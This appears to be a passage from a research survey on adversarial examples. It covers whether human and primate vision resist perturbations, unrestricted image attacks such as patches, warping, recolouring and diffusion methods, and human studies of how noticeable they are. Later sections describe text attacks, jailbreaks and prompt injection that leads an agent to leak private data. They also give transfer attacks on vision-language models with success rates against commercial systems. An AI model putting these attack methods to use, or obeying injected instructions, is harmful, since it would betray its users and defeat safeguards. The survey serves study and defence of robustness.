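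A model can also be too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes small perturbations that changed the class people saw but not the answers of robust models. Some of these models had been mathematically proven to keep their answer under any perturbation of that size, which guaranteed a mistake in these cases. Adversarial training may encourage such mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even the weaker ten-step attack used in training could make a horse look partly like a dog, and training then teaches the model to call the result a horse.

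### Does human vision prove that robustness is possible?

Elsayed and colleagues describe an argument that if the human brain can resist a class of adversarial examples, some mechanism for resisting them must exist, and engineers might be able to copy it. Human vision similarly showed that object recognition was possible long before any program could do it.

Gradient attacks can't be run on people, because nobody can compute the gradients of a brain. Experiments on people therefore rely on transferring perturbations made for neural networks. But a network can look almost immune to transferred perturbations and still do much worse under a direct attack, as the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did.

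GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 images that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' model. They warn that this does not make GPT-4 more robust than their model, because the attack was not aimed at GPT-4. The comparison with human raters has the same problem, since the attack was not aimed at them either.

A fairer comparison tests both people and networks on transferred perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues did this and found 52% for people and 85.3% for a network. People resist perturbations that transfer easily between ordinary networks, which shows that such resistance is possible, but adversarially trained networks already have much of it. The result doesn't show that any system can withstand an attacker who knows everything about it.

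The argument also has a problem with how the correct label is defined. An adversarial example must keep its correct label, which for photographs is normally whatever people say after a careful look. If a perturbation makes everyone see a dog, the correct label becomes "dog", so by this standard people as a group can never be fooled. Elsayed and colleagues could claim to have fooled hurried viewers only because unhurried viewers still gave the original label. They note that fooling people with unlimited time would require a better source of correct labels.

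Experiments on monkeys come closer to a direct attack on a brain. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They fitted a network to the recordings, attacked the network, showed the attacked images to the monkey and used the new recordings to improve the fit. After six days of this, they calculated each site's sensitivity as

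$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the response of site $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is how much that response normally varies between clean images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare neurons, which fire in spikes per second, with units in a network, which have no natural scale.

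The monkey's neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust ones. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the attack used only an approximate model of the neurons. A perturbation with an L2 distance of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class. Perturbations with an L2 distance of 1 already affected the neurons, but people trying to spot them were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

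Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) have since gained finer control. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, they used nearly imperceptible changes to raise the activity of one chosen site while leaving its neighbours almost unaffected. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times per second averaged 514 on the perturbed images. The effect of such perturbations on real human brain responses is unknown, according to *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which uses models fitted to human brain scans.

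Sensitive neurons don't necessarily make a monkey misjudge what it sees, because recognition depends on many neurons together. To explain why primate vision seems robust when individual neurons are fragile, Guo and colleagues suggest that either the brain corrects these errors across many neurons or at a later stage, or primate vision is not robust and nobody has yet found the right attack. There are also two possible explanations for Elsayed and colleagues' finding that people do better with more time. Feedback connections in the brain may protect them, or perturbations made on networks without such connections may transfer badly to a brain that has them.

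Guo and colleagues propose settling the matter by applying their method to behaviour, where researchers would refit a model to a viewer's answers after each round of attacks. Reznik and colleagues still describe direct attacks on an individual observer as experimentally difficult. They found weaknesses particular to each network, but leave open whether each person has such weaknesses too.

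## Image attacks with no limit on the size of the change

Most of the attacks described so far had to keep the change within a norm limit ε. Unrestricted attacks drop that limit. An attacker may recolour or warp a photograph, put a sticker on the object before it is photographed, or have an image generator redraw the whole scene, as long as people would still give the picture its original label. Many papers also claim that people won't notice the change, but without a norm limit, only tests on people can support that claim.

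### Why researchers dropped the limit

Real attackers seldom need an invisible change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they have to preserve and looked for a realistic case of each kind:

| What the attacker must preserve | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| Everything: no one can tell the altered input from the original | None found |
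| The content of one particular input | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| A normal appearance | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| A message or function | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated match are on the attacker's side, so they put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Papers on defences often mention an attacker who makes a self-driving car crash by altering a stop sign almost invisibly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no expertise. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Subtle changes to a licence plate are also not much use against speed cameras, because a person can review the photograph and read the plate.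 A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph would stop even the reviewer from reading it.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be useful, since the attacker can deny it more easily or keep it going for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one. People who perturb their own photographs to stop image generators from learning their appearance may come closest to needing an invisible change, because they want the pictures to look good, though they could probably tolerate some faint grain.

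Defences built to resist changes within a norm limit also fail against many other kinds of change. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) note in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a model that withstands small changes to every pixel can still fail when the picture is slightly rotated. Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at the time the best defence for that dataset. The first changed only background pixels outside a narrow margin around the digit, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The second drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the network's parameters and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

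An attacker who can choose any picture may not have to alter it. The attacker can submit ordinary pictures until the model misclassifies one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, so this would take about eight tries on average. It would take about 19 tries against an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images, so by this measure adversarial training makes a network easier to attack.

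Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, argues instead that attackers care less about how common errors are than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method finds errors reliably even though its outputs make up a vanishingly small share of all possible images.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers, with full access to a model, could submit any picture. Defenders would submit models that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attack would succeed if a panel of people agreed unanimously that the picture showed, say, a bird, and the model answered "bicycle". One such mistake would defeat a model, and the first model to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. To prevent models from always abstaining, they had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of clean images.

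### Why small perturbations still matter

An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can still make a small one, so a model that fails under a norm limit also fails without one. Resisting small perturbations is therefore necessary for robustness, provided ε is small enough that the correct label stays the same. Resisting them is far from sufficient, as the attacks on MNIST show.

Small perturbations are also much easier to test. The altered image keeps the original's label, so a program can attack and score thousands of images without anyone having to judge them. In the contest, people would have had to judge every picture the attackers submitted. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a commentary on Gilmer and colleagues, suggests that researchers like small perturbations partly because one short equation defines them and studying them requires no knowledge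 of any particular application.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, norm-bounded attacks began as a toy problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose it because it would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would also work against other attacks. By 2018 this had not happened. The best defences trained directly against the norm-bounded attack and seemed to gain little protection against others. Goodfellow still considers such work useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

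### Patches, stickers and camouflage

Attacks on physical objects need large changes because the camera loses fine detail, and the angle, distance and lighting vary between photographs. Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, describes two well-known cases. In one, a few pieces of tape made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the other, small stickers on the road made a self-driving car steer into the opposite lane. Other researchers have printed patterns on spectacle frames and T-shirts.

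The simplest version is the adversarial patch. The attacker picks a region of the picture, such as a circle on the object, and can set the pixels inside it to any value, but leaves the rest unchanged. People usually see a garish disc on an object they can still recognise, so the change is obvious but doesn't alter the correct label.

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tried to make such changes look as if they belonged there. Their attack, AdvCam, borrows from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the colours and textures of another. The attacker chooses a region and a style, such as rust stains for a traffic sign, and solves

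$$\min_{x'}\; \big(L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{content}} + L_{\text{smooth}}\big) + \lambda \max_{T} L_{\text{adv}}(T(x')).$$

The style term compares the altered picture $x'$ with the chosen style image, using statistics of which visual features occur together, regardless of where they occur. The content term keeps the objects recognisable, and the smoothness term discourages abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the network gives the wrong answer. $T$ is a random rotation, resizing, colour shift and change of background. The maximum selects the version on which the attack works worst, and improving that version makes the attack more reliable in front of a camera. The attacker raises λ until the network is fooled.

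The altered region doesn't have to touch the object. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, a changed price tag made a network classify a revolver as toilet tissue. They also printed altered pictures and photographed the prints from various angles and distances. Ordinary PGD needed an ε of 128/255, half the colour range, to get a wood texture classified as a street sign in these photographs. Even with that ε, it failed to disguise a sports jersey.

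To test how natural the digital versions looked, Duan and colleagues showed 130 people single images and asked whether each was "natural and realistic". People said yes for 19.0% of the images with a patch, 77.3% of those attacked by PGD at 16/255 and 80.7% of those attacked by AdvCam. AdvCam's camouflage clearly looks more natural than a patch. It beat PGD by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so the two may be equally noticeable.

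The viewers saw no unaltered photographs, so their judgments don't measure how natural AdvCam's images look compared with real ones. PGD at 16/255 is also a weak baseline, since it allows changes four times as large as the usual ImageNet limit.

### Warping

Other attacks keep the colours and move them around. In stAdv, the attack that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced, every pixel of the new picture takes its colour from a slightly different place in the original:

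$$x_{\text{adv}}(u, v) = x(u + \Delta u,\; v + \Delta v).$$

The shifts are usually fractions of a pixel, so the program blends the nearest original pixels. For example, a new pixel whose value is taken a quarter of the way from a pixel with brightness 100 to a neighbour with brightness 200 has brightness 125.

The attacker looks for shifts that fool the network while keeping

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

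small, where $N(p)$ contains the neighbours of pixel $p$. This sum penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently. Sliding the whole picture sideways costs nothing, whereas tearing an edge apart is expensive. The resulting distortions are smooth and strongest near the outlines of objects. People see a digit with a slightly different curve, or a bicycle whose frame seems a little bent, and there is no grain to give the attack away.

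Xiao and colleagues tested warped photographs on 93 people. People saw each original beside its warped version for two seconds, then chose the more realistic picture. They picked the warped version in 47.01% of 2,740 judgments, where guessing would give 50%. If the judgments were independent, guessing would produce a result this far from 50% less than once in 500 studies, so people probably noticed something. But their preference for the originals was slight, even with the two pictures side by side. Viewers with more than two seconds would probably have done better.

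Those photographs were made to fool an ordinary network. The attack also works on adversarially trained networks, though Xiao and colleagues did not ask people about the images used against them. On one PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the fast gradient sign method succeeded 22.8% of the time and warping 49.2%. They appear to have computed both attacks on an undefended version of the network, so attacks computed on the defended network itself would probably have succeeded more often.

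### Recolouring and regenerating

Colour attacks rely on the fact that many things, such as walls, can change colour without looking odd, although faces can't. The simplest attack, SemanticAdv, shifts the hue and saturation (how strong the colour is) of the whole picture while keeping the brightness the same. It tries up to 1,000 variants to find one that fools the network. Two later attacks work region by region. Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region using a library of colours found in similar regions of real photographs. cAdv gives a colourising network hints about which colours to use where, and adjusts the hints until the target network misclassifies the image.

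Newer attacks use diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. To alter a photograph, the attacker finds the internal code that would make the generator reproduce it, then changes the code and generates the picture again. A small change to the code can change thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, altering a texture or the shape of something in the background.

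The main difficulty is keeping the scene the same. DiffAttack uses the generator's own attention maps, which record which parts of the picture belong together, to hold the layout in place. ACA searches along a low-dimensional surface inside the generator where natural pictures are supposed to lie. AdvPP draws pictures from a probability distribution made of two factors,

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{wrong}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{original}}).$$

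The first factor is large for pictures that the target network misclassifies, and the second is large for pictures that keep the meaning of the original. A picture is likely to be sampled only if both factors are large.

### Six attacks tested on 346 people

Fazlija and colleagues tested these six colour and diffusion attacks with their SCOOTER procedure. They chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed one object and had no visible editing. The attacks targeted a network adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from a single attack, one at a time and in random order, from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). To pass, an attack needed an average rating equivalent to that of the real photographs, within the margin of 0.2.

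| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

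None of the attacks passed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. NCF fooled the network more often than any other attack, but it was also the least successful at fooling people. Its images often have strong, unrealistic colour across the whole picture. Training the network against small pixel changes had hardly protected it from these images.

AdvPP, by contrast, sharpens edges slightly and distorts the background. Its average rating fell between "unsure" and "probably modified", but it fooled the network on only about one photograph in 12. It also made people less sure of the real photographs, which got lower ratings than in the other tests. Viewers took about eight seconds per image instead of six.

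Attacks that fooled the network more often did not always look more suspicious to people. ACA and SemanticAdv looked about equally suspicious, but ACA fooled the network three times as often. SemanticAdv is the oldest and simplest of the six attacks, yet it had a smaller gap than three of the newer ones.

Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which computes its perturbations on a group of other networks and stops at the smallest change that fools a second group. Only 108 of its images fooled the target network. People rated these images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, so this attack also failed.

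Beforehand, participants read about typical edits and had to find the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The study therefore measures whether attacked images look natural to people who expect some of them to be altered. Participants never said what the pictures showed, so the study doesn't establish whether the attacks preserve the label. This is a particular concern with ACA, whose pictures only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form.

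### Automatic scores ranked the attacks wrongly

Many papers on unrestricted attacks use automatic quality scores instead of human judges. Fazlija and colleagues combined several such scores into one ranking of attacks. NCF came first, although people had found its changes the most obvious, and AdvPP, whose changes people had found the least obvious, came second to last.

One of the scores, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. NCF scored 147 and AdvPP 1,865, where lower is better. The number of images may explain part of the gap, because the distance tends to be higher for small sets. AdvPP had produced only about 240 successful images, and NCF more than 2,700.

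Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they did badly too. Fazlija and colleagues checked 15 of them, including SSIM, against the human ratings. The best overall was TOPIQ, a learned score. Its rank correlation with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.46 for SemanticAdv but close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, did better as a rough filter. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but to only 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, on the "real" side, while people's was −0.52, so it would have passed many images that people found suspicious. It is also much cheaper than human testing. Rating almost 3,000 images costs about $5, compared with about £215 to test one attack on people.

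### Did the robust target make the attacks look worse?

The study's main limitation is that its target was a network trained to ignore small pixel changes, which may force an attack to alter the picture more before it succeeds. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason the images from NCF and cAdv looked cruder than the samples in the original papers. Against an ordinary network, the same attacks might have stopped earlier and passed.

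Fazlija and colleagues tested the attacked images on four ordinary networks and counted how many networks each image fooled. This number had almost no correlation with how real the image looked to people, so obvious changes don't necessarily transfer better. But the images had all been made to attack the robust network, so the test doesn't show how they would have looked if the attacks had targeted an ordinary one. Finding out would require generating new images and paying for new ratings.

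Testing these attacks on a robust network is still a sensible way to judge whether they are useful. An attacker facing an ordinary network can use a tiny norm-bounded perturbation and has little need to recolour anything. Unrestricted attacks matter most against a network that resists small perturbations, and none of the attacks tested on such a network looked natural. This result shouldn't be extended to ordinary networks, though. In Xiao and colleagues' test, people chose warped and original photographs almost equally often, which suggests that attacks on ordinary networks can be much harder to see.

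### Pictures with no original

Some recent attacks alter no photograph at all. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, start from random noise and a text prompt, and push the picture towards a wrong class while the diffusion model is still producing it. At each step $t$ (counted down to zero as the noise disappears) they compute the gradient $g_t$ that makes the wrong class more probable, average it with earlier gradients, and add the result to the picture's internal code $z$:

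$$v_t = \beta v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad z^{*}_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + s\, v_t.$$

Here β sets the weight of earlier gradients, and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. Earlier diffusion attacks were often too strong and corrupted the images. VENOM turns the attack off as soon as the network is fooled and turns it back on if later steps undo the effect. With full access to the network, it succeeds almost every time.

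Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, change only the prompt given to the image generator Midjourney. A genetic algorithm recombines words describing features such as colour, posture, background and weather, and keeps the prompts whose pictures fool a classifier. The classifier got 4.1% of pictures wrong when the prompt simply asked for an animal, 36.5% when the words were chosen randomly, and 84.7% when the prompts were optimised. Words such as "foggy" and "humid" were especially effective, and the same conditions caused errors on real photographs.

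These pictures are generated from a prompt, so there is no original to compare them with. They can look natural, but their correct label comes from the prompt, and a generator doesn't always draw what the prompt asks for. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues first discarded more than half of the ImageNet class names because unattacked pictures made from those names were not classified as intended. An ordinary network still misclassified 28% of the unattacked pictures for the remaining names, and some of those it misclassified may have shown the wrong thing.

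Zhu and colleagues use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to keep the animal recognisable. But a perfect match adds at most 0.1 to a prompt's score, while fooling the classifier adds up to 1, so a prompt that hides the animal in fog can still score well. VENOM also measures image quality with automatic scores, including SSIM and a version of the Fréchet distance. For attacks like these, people would have to judge both what the picture shows and whether it looks real.

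### Which recent attacks are imperceptible

None of these tests shows that people can't detect an unrestricted attack. Warping comes closest, at least when people see the photographs for two seconds and the attack targets an ordinary network. AdvCam's images look about as natural as photographs with PGD noise of 16/255, but without ratings of real photographs, we can't conclude that they pass as unaltered. Images from the seven attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested do not look natural to people who are watching for edits, at least when the attacks target a robust network.

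Two of the 2026 papers discussed earlier, *Latent Transfer Attack* and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, also tested their claims on people, but neither test shows that an attack is undetectable.

Most unrestricted attacks probably preserve the label, since a recoloured or slightly bent bicycle is still a bicycle. Preserving the label is the weakest of the three senses of "imperceptible", but it is all that the pirate with the boxing match needs. Researchers have tested this sense least for these attacks, because they usually ask people whether a picture looks real, not what it shows.

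## Attacks on language models and vision-language models

Text has no equivalent of a faint change to a pixel. An attacker can raise a pixel's colour value by one step out of 255, but the smallest edit to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a whole character, which a reader can see. Look-alike letters from different alphabets are a partial exception. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) adds that people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words and broken syntax.

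In research on text, "imperceptible" has two meanings. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks almost the same as the original, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. Changing "a touching film" to "a moving film" is obvious to anyone who compares the two versions, but someone who reads only the altered version has no reason to suspect a change.

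### Who has to be deceived

In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards should block. The prompt can be pages long or complete gibberish, because the user is the attacker and there is often nobody else to hide it from. The thief in Gilmer and colleagues' table, who only wants to unlock a stolen phone, is in much the same position. A jailbreak is an adversarial example only in a loose sense, because it doesn't need to start from an original input whose correct label must stay the same.

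Going unnoticed matters again when the attacker is a third party. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, document or image that someone else's AI system will process, hoping the system will follow them and, for example, send out private data. The user is now the victim and could step in if they noticed the instructions. How well the attacker must hide them depends on whether anyone looks at the material. People may read a short email before giving it to a model, but an AI agent working on its own may open dozens of pages that nobody checks.

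Text that has to persuade people is harder to alter. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, describe a fake news story that got past an automatic detector after an attacker changed some of its words. The new version contained names that don't exist, so it was unlikely to convince a reader. They argue that such a text must keep its original meaning and look as if a person wrote it.

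### Word substitutions tested on readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine attacks that replace words in short reviews until a classifier confuses positive with negative. Each of 378 people first read five altered and five unaltered texts, labelled them as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered them. The table shows six of the attacks:

| Attack | People gave the original label | People suspected a computer |
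|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

People disagreed with the original label for 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For four of the nine attacks, people's labels were not significantly worse than for unaltered texts. None of the nine attacks produced texts that looked as natural as real reviews.

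BAE and CLARE choose replacements with a language model that predicts which words fit a gap. "Good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps, which probably explains why people labelled the altered texts little better than chance. CLARE also introduced the fewest grammar errors, according to people who saw both versions, so fluent text is not evidence that the meaning was preserved.

FGA comes closest to meeting both requirements. It may have had an advantage because it changes at most 20% of the words, while most of the other attacks could change up to 40%. People were more suspicious of texts with a larger share of changed words, but the accuracy of their labels did not depend on that share. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found clearest, which is not far above the rate for real reviews.

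These readers knew that some texts might be altered, and the study deliberately included equal numbers of small and large changes. Attacks in practice might produce a different mix. All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words.

### Images that change what a model describes

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and converts them into lists of numbers, called visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts, so norm-bounded attacks are possible again.

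Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked the open model Qwen3-VL with full access to its parameters. To make a dog look like a cat to the model, they choose a picture of a cat and match its visual tokens position by position:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

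Here $f_i$ is the token at position $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and the cosine is 1 when two tokens point in the same direction. Qwen3-VL produces four such sets of tokens, and the attack averages over them. Moving a token towards the cat also moves it away from the dog, so the attack removes the old content while adding the new.

Zhang and colleagues counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original object was there. At 4/255, 38.2% of 469 pairs of pictures met this standard, and the model at least confirmed the target in 80.6%. At 8/255, half the 16/255 that many attacks on these models use, the figures were 64.4% and 98.3%. Sometimes the model merged the two pictures, for example by describing the target's tabby cat on the stone steps where the original picture showed a dog.

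On video, complete replacement reached 35.9% at 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Redgrave and Czajka's viewers almost always missed perturbations of that size in bird photographs, so the video perturbations may well be undetectable too. But Zhang and colleagues did not test them on people, or require them to survive the compression and resizing that many websites apply to uploaded pictures.

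### Transfer to commercial models

Attackers can't compute gradients for commercial models, so they usually compute a perturbation on open vision encoders and rely on it also working on the commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which makes random crops of the attacked picture resemble crops of a target picture. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

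M-Attack's gradients turn out to be very noisy. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* measured the gradients of successive crops and found that they pointed in almost unrelated directions, even where the crops overlapped. Its improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of $K$ crops at every step. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crops' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

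$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

With the usual ten crops and uncorrelated errors, averaging removes 90% of the variance.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that concentrates the perturbation on the parts of a picture that most affect the model's answers. To find them, VISTA covers different regions with grey patches and asks the model questions about the result. This takes 121 queries per picture. A version that queries an open model instead is only 4 to 6 points less successful.

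The table shows how often each attack made a model describe the target picture, based on 100 pairs of pictures:

| Model and attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, VISTA | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, VISTA | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA | 1% | at most 5% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% |
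| GPT-6 Luna, M-Attack-V2 | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7, M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 | not reported | not reported | 97% |

The exact rates vary between experiments. On GPT-6 Astra at 16/255, for instance, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 60% of the time in the paper's main comparison and 53% on a larger set of 1,000 pairs.

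Both papers use 16/255 as their standard limit, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, the attacks mostly fail. Zhang and colleagues often succeeded at 4/255 on other models when they had full access to them, so these failures don't show that the models in these two papers are robust to such small changes.

A perturbation of 16/255 is often visible. In the test described earlier, people caught 42% of M-Attack-V2's images at this limit. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, which used a different kind of perturbation on photographs of faces, volunteers picked out the altered picture 88.3% of the time at 16/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe their images as visually indistinguishable from the originals because ε limits the change, but the people in their study judged only the models' answers, not the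 images. By contrast, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does not claim that its perturbations of 8/255 are invisible, because some are perceptible on close inspection.

The success rates also depend on what counts as success. In both studies, another AI model scores the similarity between the descriptions of the attacked picture and the target from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.3 counts as success. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold to 0.5, VISTA's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 97% to 69%, and at 0.8 it was 28%. Only 22% of GPT-5's descriptions matched all three keywords chosen for the target. Human judges agreed with the 0.3 threshold in 93.7% of 300 cases, so the attack usually redirects the description but seldom reproduces the target in detail.

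Newer models are not always harder to attack. The newer GPT models were harder in two comparisons. The original M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. The newer Claude model appeared easier to attack. M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test and 85% on Sonnet 5.5 in the M-Attack-V2 study, but the Claude comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and settings.

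Reasoning about the image gives little protection against these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3, a model that can zoom in on parts of an image while working out its answer. In some cases o3 noted a suspicious area and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

Results can be hard to compare even when ε is the same. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a 97% fooling rate on GPT-4o at 16/255. The M-Attack-V2 paper tested the same attack on six newer commercial models, where it succeeded at most 4% of the time. But that test counted only answers that matched the target, and it used substitutes for some of the attack's reference images, which had not been released. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more robust the newer models are.

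### The dispute over progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that such problems are now typical, and that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier attacks on image classifiers.

Attacks on language models are hard to define, partly because the input has no natural limit. Image researchers needed a norm to limit changes to the input because the correct answer depends on the picture, and replacing a cat with a dog would prove nothing. A language model's safeguards should hold for every prompt, so researchers have no natural ε with which to compare attacks or defences on equal terms. They also have no formal definition of a harmful answer. It is even unclear what counts as an attack, since a model that merely repeats harmful text supplied by the user reveals no new weakness. Some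 studies also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless for an image classifier because the attacker could simply train it to be inaccurate.

Finding the worst input is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can use the gradient to change a pixel slightly, but words have no small changes, so a program has to search among separate alternatives. Automated attacks outperform people against image classifiers, but people still find stronger attacks on language models by hand, while programs tend to produce gibberish. This makes defense harder as well, because adversarial training works best with a program that reliably finds the worst input.

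Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score while making the same mistakes as the judge. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) adds that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make a fair comparison impossible.

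The argument is weaker for some attacks. Image perturbations still have a norm limit, although the models' answers are open-ended. Researchers can often check directly whether a prompt injection succeeded, for example by seeing whether an agent sent an unauthorised email. Rando and colleagues accept this, but point out that realistic test environments take a lot of resources to build and that the attacker's text is still unconstrained.

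Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views, including that the field has become harder because it has moved from toy problems to real security. They accept work on real systems, but want researchers to state whether they aim to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. For work that aims to advance understanding, they recommend narrower, formally defined problems, like norm-bounded attacks on images.

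Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a language model can always refuse to explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can divide a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Others think that layers of filters, and secrecy about how the filters work, may reduce failures enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these defenses protect users, but say they also stop outsiders from testing the system thoroughly.

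Newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks. The results on GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern. M-Attack's success rate fell to 40%, but M-Attack-V2 reached 60%, and 73% when it used two more open models to compute the perturbation.

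## Explanations from linearity and high-dimensional geometry

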